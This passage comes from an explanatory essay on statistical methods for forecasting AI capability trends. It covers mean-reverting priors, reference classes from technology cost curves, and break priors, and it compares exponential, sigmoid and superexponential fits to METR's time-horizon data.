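Even several decades of data may not be enough. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated forecasters who use Bayes' rule to learn how a short-term interest rate behaves. In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a random walk and a temporary part that reverts to zero. The forecasters know this but must learn how fast the temporary part reverts and what share of the shocks is permanent.

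In one version, 95 percent of a temporary deviation remains after a quarter, so it takes 3.4 years to halve. The forecasters initially expect only about 40 percent to remain, which would mean halving in little more than two months. After 275 quarters of data, almost 70 years, their estimate was still well below the true 95 percent on average across 500 simulated histories.

Learning was slow partly because slow reversion and permanent shocks look alike, and either could keep interest rates high for longer than expected. With permanent shocks almost eliminated, the forecasters learned much faster but still needed quite a few decades. The 70 years also partly reflect a confident prior that was wrong, since the true value was five and a half standard deviations above the centre of their prior for the reversion speed. Farmer and colleagues say that learning is quick for other kinds of series,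 such as those with short-lived fluctuations of constant size.

The length of the record matters relative to the speed of reversion. Seventy years covers about 20 of these 3.4-year half-lives, but the five-model series of AI time horizons covers only two half-lives if a gap in the growth rate takes 17 months to halve.

In the simulations, forecasters who expected deviations to fade too quickly tended to miss in the same direction twice in a row, with an average correlation of 0.16 between successive one-quarter errors, while those who expected too much persistence tended to miss in alternating directions, with a correlation of −0.34. A run of forecasts that are all too low during a boom is therefore a reason to lower k, although a handful of forecasts gives only a rough estimate of the correlation.

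A prior that is reasonable given past data can also lead to poor forecasts. In the earlier version of the paper, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) searched for the beliefs about interest rates in 1951 that would best explain professional forecasters' later errors. They found that the forecasters would have had to expect mostly temporary fluctuations. That expectation was reasonable after a long period of gold and silver standards, but interest rates then rose for three decades and fell for almost four. Because the economists chose the beliefs to fit the errors, their result shows that such a prior could explain the errors but doesn't show that anyone held it.

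A flat prior doesn't solve the problem. In the interest-rate application, flat initial beliefs would not have made the forecasts appreciably more accurate. "Flat" is also ambiguous for a reversion speed, k. A prior flat in k between 0 and 4 gives a 50 percent probability that a gap halves in about four months or less, while a prior flat in the halving time between zero and seven years gives only 5 percent.

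### Rates from comparable technologies

The most useful source for m is a set of similar quantities with longer records, which forecasters call a *reference class*. Farmer and Lafond assembled one from the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. The table gives some of their estimates, converted from natural logarithms to halvings of cost.

| Technology | Halvings of cost a year | Standard deviation of the yearly change (halvings) |
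|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Laser diodes | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Solar modules | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The first five technologies halved in cost much faster than the other 48, none of which exceeded 0.17 halvings a year. The median technology took about ten years to halve in cost.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI belongs with the five fast technologies. These rates are positive and skewed, so the forecaster works with their logarithms. The geometric mean of the five is 0.76 a year. After allowing for the small sample, the forecaster would expect a sixth technology of the same kind to typically differ from this mean by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, which is a standard deviation of 0.35 on the natural-log scale. The forecaster can use this mean and standard deviation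 to set the prior for m.

The five-model series of time horizons has a slope of 2.4 doublings a year. If the rate is constant, the slope measures the long-run rate m with a standard error of 0.24, and combining it with the prior gives an estimate of 2.2 for m. If the rate instead reverts to m with k = 0.5 and q = 1, it may have been above or below m for most of the 2.7 years the series covers. The standard error is then about 0.85, and the same prior and data give an estimate of 1.3. These figures only illustrate the method, but they show that the weight given to the reference class depends on k and q.

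The choice of reference class matters at least as much. With all 53 technologies included, the prior for m would centre on 0.1. If the forecaster instead picks the five fastest because AI is also fast, the data have already influenced the prior. The units are also a problem, because nobody knows whether a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a halving of cost. The spread between technologies probably carries over to AI better than the average does, so a forecaster could centre the prior on AI's own long record and take only the prior's width from the reference class.

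Farmer and Lafond's test of their forecasts also supports a small q for the costs of established technologies. For every technology and starting year, they estimated the average rate from the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. When they lengthened the estimation period from 4 to 16 changes, the errors shrank roughly as expected if each technology's rate is constant. If rates had changed a lot over time, the older data would have helped less. At horizons beyond 11 years, where there are fewer data, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

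Pooling can also help estimate parameters that no single series can estimate precisely. Farmer and Lafond needed to estimate how strongly a fast year tends to follow another fast year. Their estimates for single technologies covered the full possible range, from −1 to 1, so they used one value for all of them. Even the pooled value depended on the method. It was 0.25 when they averaged the individual estimates and 0.63 when they matched the size of the forecast errors. The same approach could give a shared k and q, with similar uncertainty.

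Farmer and Lafond built this reference class by starting with 66 technologies and dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a prior based on the remaining 53 gives too little probability to stagnation.

### A long-run rate tied to its cause

A prior for m can also come from whatever drives the trend. An *experience curve* is the relation between a product's cost and the total number of units made so far, in which each doubling of that total lowers the cost by the same factor. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied this relation for 51 products and technologies. They write it in terms of changes:

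change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock.

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the cost also falls at a constant rate, and the curve gives the same forecast as an exponential trend. Production grew fairly smoothly for most of the products, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

They differ when the growth of production is about to change. If cost halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, and production doubles every two years, then cost halves every six years, an m of 0.17 a year. If production will soon double only every four years, m should be 0.08, although the cost data show no sign of a slowdown. Lafond and colleagues assumed in their tests that future production is known, but a real forecaster would have to predict it. They also caution that lower costs can raise production, so the relation may not be purely causal.

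### The age of the trend

When a forecaster doesn't know what drives a trend and has nothing to compare it with, Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) proposes using the trend's age. His rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, is that an unexplained process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects it to last another seven years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends in less than two.

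The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing the trend at a special moment. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total life, there is a 50 percent chance that it falls in the second half, in which case the time left is shorter than the age. More generally, for a trend of age a,

probability that it lasts at least another y years = a / (a + y).

For an age of seven years, the formula gives a 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years, which matches the essay's figure, and a 25 percent chance of lasting at least another 21. The median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite, so the essay's phrase "on average" is not quite right.

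The main objection is that the rule holds only for some processes. Under the formula, a trend's chance of ending in the next short interval is 1/(a + y) per year, which falls as the trend gets older. This may describe a trend whose survival is evidence of a robust cause. But a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next year doesn't depend on its age, and a trend that uses up a limited resource, such as the money available for data centres, becomes more likely to end each year. The essay restricts the rule to "conditions of true ignorance", and its author says he doesn't know what the assumed distribution means for AI. Forecasters know something about budgets, chips and electricity, so for AI the rule is at most a starting point.

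The result also depends on what counts as the trend. In mid-2026, the growth in AI capability since 2019 was about seven years old, and the faster growth in time horizons since the start of 2024 was about two and a half years old. The same formula gives the faster growth a 44 percent chance of ending within two years. A forecaster could believe both figures and expect AI to keep improving, but more slowly.

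### Why people flatten trends

Many forecasters set m and k by eye, without writing them down. When people extend a rising series by hand, they usually draw it less steeply than the data imply, which psychologists call *trend damping*. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations. People might start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend, they might move their forecasts towards the average of the other series in the experiment, or they might have learned from experience that real trends tend to flatten.

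In the first experiment, participants saw 50 past sales figures on a graph and clicked to predict the next eight. They predicted too little growth for most of the steeper, accelerating curves and too much for curves that were already levelling off strongly. The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy, but their forecasts were again too shallow for steep lines and too steep for shallow ones. Adjusting too little from the last point can't explain forecasts that are steeper than the trend.

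In the first two experiments, people extended the same line more steeply if the other series they had worked with were steep. But in the third experiment each person saw only one series, and the 965 people analysed still flattened straight and accelerating trends and exaggerated the growth of trends that were levelling off. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people combine the graph with their experience of how fast things usually grow.

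A Bayesian forecaster with a prior for m does much the same. Noise generally made the participants deviate more from the trend, just as a posterior moves closer to the prior when the data are noisier. Whether damping is an error depends on where the series comes from. Damping made the forecasts worse in the experiments, where the trends continued exactly, but it has often improved statistical forecasts in collections of real business and economic series. The experiments do not show that people damp by the right amount.

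Experience with one kind of series can mislead people about another. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study by Keren in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. Both groups predicted too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, were much closer. Someone used to technologies that improve by 7 percent a year may forecast far too little growth for an AI trend. Labels also affect forecasts. Participants predicted higher values when the graph showed profits than when it showed losses. A forecaster who sketches a cautious trend by hand and then applies a mean-reverting prior damps the trend twice.

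### Should exponential trends get the benefit of the doubt?

Some forecasters argue that we should generally presume an exponential trend will continue until there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives three examples of experts who flattened trends too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and official forecasters of solar power repeatedly expected yearly installations to stop growing. Both trends continued well past the predicted turn. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, a US business school, fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but according to the essay, the next model released contradicted that forecast.

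Such mistakes are also to be expected because analysts can usually see the current source of growth and its limits, but not what will replace it. The essay's graph of airspeed records covers several generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limit and was replaced by a better one. A forecaster who knew only about propellers would have predicted a maximum speed that jets soon exceeded.

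The opposing argument is that these examples are a biased sample, because an essay about people who predicted the end of a trend too early leaves out trends that did end. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, and anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the following years. A good fit to past data doesn't show that a trend will continue, because the early part of an S-shaped curve is almost identical to an exponential. A count of how often trends of a given age and type continued would make the case for the presumption stronger.

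Farmer and Lafond's study comes closest to such a count, and it supports the presumption for technology costs over about a decade. It is less relevant to AI time horizons, which grow faster than any of the 53 costs fell. The presumption seems to justify a small k for forecasts of the next year or two, but it is much weaker for distant dates, since both sides accept that exponential growth has to end at some point.

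### Gradual change or sudden breaks

People who argue about when a trend will end usually have a sudden break in mind, whereas a mean-reverting rate changes a little all the time. A *break prior* keeps the rate constant until a break and then draws a new one at random. Let λ be the chance of a break per year and m the average of the new rates. The chance of no break within h years is exp(−λh), so

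expected rate after h = g exp(−λh) + m(1 − exp(−λh)) = m + (g − m) exp(−λh).

This is the formula for a mean-reverting rate, with λ in place of k. The two priors therefore give the same expected rate and level, but very different individual paths. With a current rate of 4.12, a long-run rate of 1.86 and a λ of 0.5, the expected rate after one year is 3.23. Under gradual reversion, the actual rate is probably near 3.23. Under the break prior, there is a 61 percent probability that the rate is still exactly 4.12, and otherwise it has jumped to a new value.

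If the prior assumes gradual change, every new measurement above the forecast raises the estimated rate a little. If it assumes rare breaks, the forecaster treats a moderate surprise mostly as measurement error, but two or three large surprises in a row can change the estimate completely. A break prior can also allow for a sudden acceleration, since the rate after a break can be higher than before.

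A handful of points can't show whether a trend is better described by gradual change or by rare, large breaks. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks, but the forecast errors show little sign of the extra extreme values that rare, large breaks would cause, which is weak evidence that technology costs change gradually. A forecaster who expects a specific event, such as a limit on chip supply, still has a good reason to use a break prior.

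The age-of-trend rule can be included in this prior by making λ fall over time. For a seven-year-old trend, λ starts at 1/7 per year, and the chance of no break within the next 20 years is 26 percent. If λ stayed at 1/7, that chance would be 6 percent.

### Averaging over priors

A forecaster who can't choose between priors can average the forecasts they produce, with weights from Bayes' rule. *A Bayesian Evaluation of Alternative Models of Trend Inflation* (Clark and Doh, 2011) does this for US inflation. The paper's models differ in the long-run value to which inflation returns. This value is constant in one model, follows a random walk in others, equals the long-run forecast from surveys of experts in another, and equals the previous quarter's inflation in another.

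They scored each model by its *predictive likelihood*, the probability it gave to each new figure using only earlier data. Even with data from 1960 to 2011, they found no clear winner. For the price index of the whole economy, the best model got a weight of about 45 percent and the next two about 20 percent each. For consumer prices without food and energy, a random walk and the survey forecasts did about equally well. The ranking also changed over time, so a forecaster who picked the best model at one date might have done better with another later.

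Clark and Doh based their parameter priors on older data. They used inflation from 1913 to 1946 to set priors for 1947 to 1959, then used the results for 1947 to 1959 to set priors for the main period. AI has no comparable earlier record, so people who forecast AI depend more on reference classes and judgment.

With only a few points, the weights stay close to their starting values. Suppose a random-walk rate and a mean-reverting rate each get a weight of one half. In the earlier example with METR's doubling times, their expected levels differ by 0.48 doublings after one year and 3.27 after three. Averaging the two forecasts adds a quarter of the squared difference to the variance, which on its own gives a standard deviation of 0.24 doublings after one year and 1.6 after three. The averaged forecast therefore includes uncertainty about which prior is right, which each separate forecast leaves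 out. Its mean may lie in a range that is unlikely under both priors, so it helps to show the separate forecasts as well.

### A procedure for choosing the settings

The first step is to turn k into a *half-life*, the time in which a gap between the current rate and m halves:

half-life = 0.69 / k.

Few people have an opinion about whether k is 0.5 or 1, but they can discuss how long an unusually fast period of AI progress would take to lose half of its extra speed. This half-life is about 17 months if k is 0.5 and about 8 months if k is 1. A temporary cause, such as a one-off rise in spending, suggests a short half-life, while a lasting cause, such as a permanently larger research workforce, suggests a long one.

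The next step is to choose q together with k, because the long-run standard deviation of the rate is √(q/(2k)). A forecaster who thinks the rate usually stays within v of its long-run value can set q to 2kv². The following table shows what happens when q is not set this way, for a long-run rate of 1.86 doublings a year.

| Half-life | k | q | Long-run standard deviation of the rate | Share of the time with a negative rate | Share of the time above 6 doublings a year |
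|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 17 months | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 18% | 2% |
| 6.9 years | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 | 20% | 3% |
| 6.9 years | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3% | under 0.1% |

A q of 1 is acceptable with the short half-life but not with the long one, because the best available model would then get worse a fifth of the time.

Formulas like these don't cover every feature of a path, so the third step is to simulate from the prior before using the data. The forecaster draws values of m, k and q, draws a starting rate, and lets the rate and the level change monthly for ten years. After repeating this a few hundred times, the forecaster plots the paths and looks for absurd ones, such as a frontier that declines for years or training runs that would soon cost more than the world economy produces. If many paths are absurd, the settings need to change. If only a few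 are, the forecaster can discard them and draw again. Clark and Doh did something similar when they discarded parameter draws that made inflation explode.

The forecaster should reject only paths that are impossible or nearly so, and keep those that are merely surprising. Deleting every path that grows faster than expected builds the expected answer into the prior. It also helps to write down the prior's settings before fitting the data, because afterwards it is tempting to call a path absurd when it disagrees with the latest point.

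The last step is to report the forecast under at least three settings. The three in the table below all start from a current rate of 3 doublings a year, and the numbers are again only illustrative.

| Setting | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years | Rate after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 6 months, m = 1.3 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times | 34 times | 1.3 |
| Half-life of 17 months, m = 1.9 | 2.7 times | 6.8 times | 170 times | 2.1 |
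| No reversion | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times | 3.0 |

The three-year forecasts differ by a factor of 15, mostly because of the assumptions about m and k. A reader who sees only the middle row would not know this.

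## Fitting curves to AI time horizons

Most published forecasts of AI time horizons fit a family of curves, such as straight lines on the log scale, to the data, with no explicit long-run rate, reversion speed or volatility. Like the least-squares line, any such family is a strict prior on the growth rate, because it rules out every path outside it.

### What each curve assumes about the rate

In the following table, t is time in years, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are parameters the forecaster estimates.

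| Family | Level | Rate | Future of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | b | Never changes |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | Changes by 2c every year |
| Power law | a + bt^p | bp × t^(p − 1) | Keeps rising if p is above 1, falls towards zero if p is below 1 |
| Saturating curve | a + L × σ(w(t − t₀)) | Lw × σ × (1 − σ) | Falls to zero |
| Finite-time singularity | a − c × log₂(T − t) | 1.44c / (T − t) | Becomes infinite at date T |

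A quadratic lets the rate change only at a constant pace, so a rate that has been rising must keep rising by the same amount every year. Fitting a saturating curve means assuming that growth will end, so the data only help determine when. None of these families lets the rate rise for a few years and then settle at a new value, although technologies quite often behave that way.

The five-model series from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 contains very little information about c, the extra parameter of a quadratic. The best-fitting c is 0.26, with a standard error of 0.38 if each measurement has an error of half a doubling. The next table compares the straight line with the best-fitting quadratic and with quadratics whose c is one standard error lower or higher. The figures only illustrate the calculation.

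| c | Rate in November 2025 | Growth over the next 3 years (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0 (straight line) | 2.4 | 7 |
| 0.26 (best fit) | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.64 | 4.3 | 19 |

The lowest and highest three-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

A strict prior can still forecast better than a flexible one, because each extra parameter adds noise. In March, for example, METR (2026) compared ways of estimating a single AI's time horizon. It left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family from the others. A success curve with one slope shared by all AIs predicted better than curves with a separate slope for each AI, even though the true slopes probably differ a little.

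### Four curves through the same results

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four of these families to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI and then fits a trend to the horizons. Moss estimated everything together with an *item response model*, a method from educational testing that infers the abilities of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers:

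probability of success = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

A task's discrimination is how sharply it separates strong AIs from weak ones. The task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, with some random deviation. An AI's ability is the trend curve's value at its release date, plus a random deviation. The deviations in difficulty are large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

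Moss compared the curves using a *leave-one-out* score, which sums the log probabilities that a model assigns to results left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted probabilities were equally accurate, with an average squared error of 0.067. Moss concludes that the data are not enough to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth.

This conclusion seems right, but the score is a weak test of the curves. If Moss left out one task result at a time, as is usual with this score, the AI's other results would show how capable it is, so the trend curve would barely affect the prediction. Leaving out whole AIs, especially the latest ones, would test the curves more directly.

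The curves give quite different dates for a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years.

| Curve | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |

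The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. The mean dates at which the other three curves reach the one-month horizon are within 10 months of each other, and their mean dates for the 125-year horizon are within 31 months.

Each interval assumes that its own family of curves is correct. A reader who saw only the straight line's interval for 125 years would think a date before June 2031 was very unlikely, although the other two curves have mean dates before then. Giving the saturating curve a weight of a quarter, for example, would put nearly a quarter of the probability on "never", so there would be no average date. Moss adds that each interval is too narrow even if its family is correct, because the model treats the human times as exact.

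Moss also tried fitting a curve with a finite-time singularity. The posterior for the singularity's date was practically the same as the prior, so the estimated date mainly reflects the prior rather than the data.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice of curve. With a straight line, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's original straight line, which starts in 2019 and has a doubling time of six or seven months, reaches a one-month horizon in 2030, according to METR's January note (2026). The dates when the two straight lines reach that horizon are therefore further apart than the dates for Moss's straight line and quadratic.

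A METR researcher commented on the post that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards, and that the other curves would fit the early years badly. When Moss added the older models, the scores still differed by only about 3 points, but the longer record had a visible bend that a single smooth curve could not fit well.

### A disagreement about the level

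METR's staff objected more strongly to what Moss wrote about 80 percent horizons. These can be defined using either a task of average difficulty for its length or a randomly chosen task of that length. The second definition gives a much shorter horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's figures were about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own estimate was 42 minutes.

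Moss had written that METR's method roughly follows the first definition and so greatly overstates what AIs can do reliably. The METR researcher replied that the method is closer to the second, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length. Moss accepted the correction. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80 percent horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were low partly because they include tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is.

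This disagreement affects the level much more than the rate. The longer of Moss's two figures is 22 times the shorter, or about 4.5 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, using the shorter figure delays the straight-line forecast by about 19 months for any threshold. With the quadratic, which is growing faster by then, the delay is only 10 or 11 months.

### A line with a break

Moss wanted to try a straight line that changes slope once, around the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models, but the computation would have taken too long. A data science student later fitted one and reported the result in a comment. The fitted line changes slope in early 2024 and is nearly eight times as steep afterward.

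The student compared the broken line with a single straight line by *stacking*, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts left-out data. The broken line received 64 percent of the weight. This figure measures how useful the broken line is in the mixture, not the probability that a break occurred. The student found that the two models fit almost equally well and said the result leaned toward the broken line but didn't clearly favor it.

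A forecast from the broken line assumes one break in the past and none in the future, which is hard to defend. If one break in the seven years since 2019 is typical, the chance of another within three years is about 35 percent. A forecaster who accepts the 2024 break should therefore combine the fitted line with the break prior described earlier, which allows a new slope to begin at any time.

### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

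Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, are the Wharton team whose forecast of a slowdown Scott Alexander's essay criticised. They fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 frontier models:

horizon = γ × σ(δt + constant).

Growth in minutes is fastest at the *inflection point* and slows after it. Their best fit puts this point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had mentioned a sigmoid fit in its original paper but placed the inflection point far in the future.

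METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts equally for every model, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. With the values in METR's January table, a 10 percent error is 0.35 minutes for GPT-4 and 21 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 3,700 times as much. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models and very little on the years of exponential growth before them.

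The sigmoid also restricts the rate more than its S-shape suggests. On the log scale, its rate is

1.44δ × (1 − horizon/γ),

which can only fall. At the inflection point the horizon is γ/2, half of its ceiling, so the curve allows less than one further doubling, ever. If the true frontier in June 2025 was between METR's figures for o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), a sigmoid with its inflection then has a ceiling of four to seven hours.

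The sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential curve has one of 340, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But GPT-5's 95 percent interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so the points are far too uncertain to justify a fit within 5 minutes. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because its parameters were chosen to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models fitted in different ways is unfair and that they tested every model on the data used to fit it.

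Their second model, which has more theory behind it, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base abilities of language models and one for the gains from training them to reason step by step. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the components level off one by one, and stops once the last one has leveled off.

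The crucial assumption is the number of components. If a new technology arrived every 18 months and each one eventually multiplied the horizon by eight, the long-run trend would be a steady two doublings a year. A model with only two components must level off, whatever the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. Their prior is that no further advance as large as reasoning will come, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

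A 2026 study of time horizons without written reasoning gives some evidence about the base component. In one variant, the doubling time is 319 days (interval 155 to 612), or 1.1 doublings a year (0.6 to 2.4). This is well below the 4.1 that METR estimates for frontier models since 2024, as expected if reasoning caused much of the recent growth. But the range includes METR's long-run rate of 1.9, and a fit that assumes a constant doubling time cannot show whether growth is levelling off.

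### How later models compared

Ge and colleagues claimed that METR's data do not support exponential growth and that a plateau fits them about as well. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to forecast rigorously. Critics mostly responded to the stronger claim. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint appeared and effectively debunked it "in real time".

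Anthropic's model was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours. This is well above the ceiling of four to seven hours, and even METR's lowest alternative estimates, at a little over seven hours, are slightly above it. However, the lower end of the 95 percent interval, 5.3 hours, falls within the ceiling's range. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which makes an inflection in June 2025 very hard to believe.

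The later models do not rule out saturating curves in general, because a forecaster can refit the sigmoid with a higher ceiling and a later inflection. The two-component model has also been tested less, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and METR's older tasks can no longer measure the strongest AI models reliably.

### Doublings that get shorter

Growth is *superexponential* if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The best-known forecast to use such a curve is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its models assigned a probability of about 40 percent each to an exponential curve and to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

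If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes less than 10D in total, where D is the first doubling time. With the forecasters' median of 4.5 months for D, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. It doubles about 15 times in the first 36 months and about 36 times in the first 44, compared with 8 and about 10 times at a constant doubling time. The curve therefore has a finite-time singularity, and its date depends only on D and the 10 percent reduction.

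A computational physicist who examined the model's code in 2025 criticised it because starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would barely change the date when the curve reaches a very long horizon. The critic also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10 percent figure as certain, although the result was very sensitive to it. The forecasters later added uncertainty about that figure.

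The critic then fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data. They matched the past data almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other had reached a horizon of a few months by then. The critic also drew six curves for the 80 percent horizon and noted when each would reach two thresholds that the AI 2027 forecasters had linked to superhuman coding.

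| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast exponential growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth keeps speeding up slowly, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential growth continues | 2031 | 2035 |
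| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The critic didn't consider the six equally likely and endorsed none of them. The two fastest now look wrong, since the 80 percent horizon that METR published in May 2026 was about three hours, far short of 1.5 months (about 250 working hours).

The critic's own prior favours simple curves. Because there were only 11 data points, the critic agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential, and wanted strong theory or good evidence before adding parameters. The AI 2027 forecasters paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes the critique identified, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

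### How much weight the fit deserves

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, argued after the release of GPT-5 that a superexponential fit to METR's horizons should get less than 5 percent weight. He expects growth to become superexponential eventually, once AI substantially speeds up AI research, but claims that the current measurements provide almost no evidence of when this will happen.

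Like the LessWrong post that predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, Hilton attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, because the computing power used for it started low and cannot keep growing so fast. Another technique may cause a similar burst, but the size and shape of the current one don't show how often that happens. The longer record is better evidence because it may contain earlier bursts.

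Hilton also gives a reason to expect exponential growth. A task twice as long gives an AI feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the horizon should too.

The weight on the quadratic strongly affects forecasts for distant dates. Judging by its interval, Moss's quadratic implies perhaps an 85 percent chance that the horizon reaches 125 years before 2031, while the straight line implies almost none. The overall probability is therefore about 4 percent with a 5 percent weight on the quadratic and over 40 percent with equal weights.

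Instead of a superexponential fit, Hilton suggests using the past year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the past five years' trend to forecast five years ahead. This is close to a prior with a mean-reverting rate, but taken literally it implies a stronger slowdown. With METR's figures, two years at the rate since 2024 give 8.2 doublings, and seven years at the rate since 2019 give 13.0. That leaves 4.8 doublings for the final five years, or about one a year, half the long-run rate. A rate that reverts to 1.9 doublings a year with a k of 0.5 gives about 17 doublings in seven years. Hilton says that gradually declining weights would be better than a cut-off and that his error bars are very wide.

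### The conceptual case for faster growth

One of the AI Futures forecasters replied to Hilton and mostly agreed with him about the data. The forecaster gives weight to superexponential growth mainly for conceptual reasons, so a weak statistical fit doesn't count much against it.

One reason is that each tenfold increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks requires planning, investigating subtle bugs and correcting mistakes. Somebody who can already make steady progress for a million years would need hardly any new skills to continue for ten million. Hilton isn't convinced, because combining the results of ten enormous projects could be harder than completing each one.

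The other reason, given in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is that some future AI will outperform humans at tasks of every length. Its horizon should therefore be infinite, so the trend must at some point rise towards infinity. The model still lets users choose exponential or even slower growth.

Hilton's objection is that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. In a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Hilton discusses in another post, an AI has the same chance λ of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Its probability of completing a task of length L is then exp(−λL), and

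50% horizon = 0.69 / λ.

Halving the failure rate λ doubles the horizon, so if λ falls exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially. The horizon is infinite only if λ is zero. For example, an AI that completes million-year tasks 99 percent of the time would still have a finite horizon, of about 69 million years.

Ord's model may be wrong for very capable AIs. If an AI finds and repairs its mistakes, its failure rate could fall as a task goes on, and the probability of success might never drop to 50 percent. The forecaster found Hilton's objection the strongest argument against a singularity, but still guessed, without much confidence, that such an AI would have an infinite horizon on tasks that contained no errors or ambiguities.

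Hilton's prior is that a temporary burst will fade, so the rate should return towards its long-run average until AI speeds up research. The AI Futures forecasters expect each doubling to be easier than the last, even without AI speeding up research. METR's data cannot settle which prior is better, because the conceptual arguments are about tasks lasting months, years or longer, and METR measured its horizons on much shorter tasks.

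Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, thinks there is a good argument for superexponential growth eventually, but very little data on how strong it will be. One parameter in the AI Futures model sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. According to METR, changing it can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Other assumptions matter a lot too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' earlier model did, mostly because they changed how they model AI's contribution to research. These changes affected their views more than the new evidence did.

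### Evidence from mathematics

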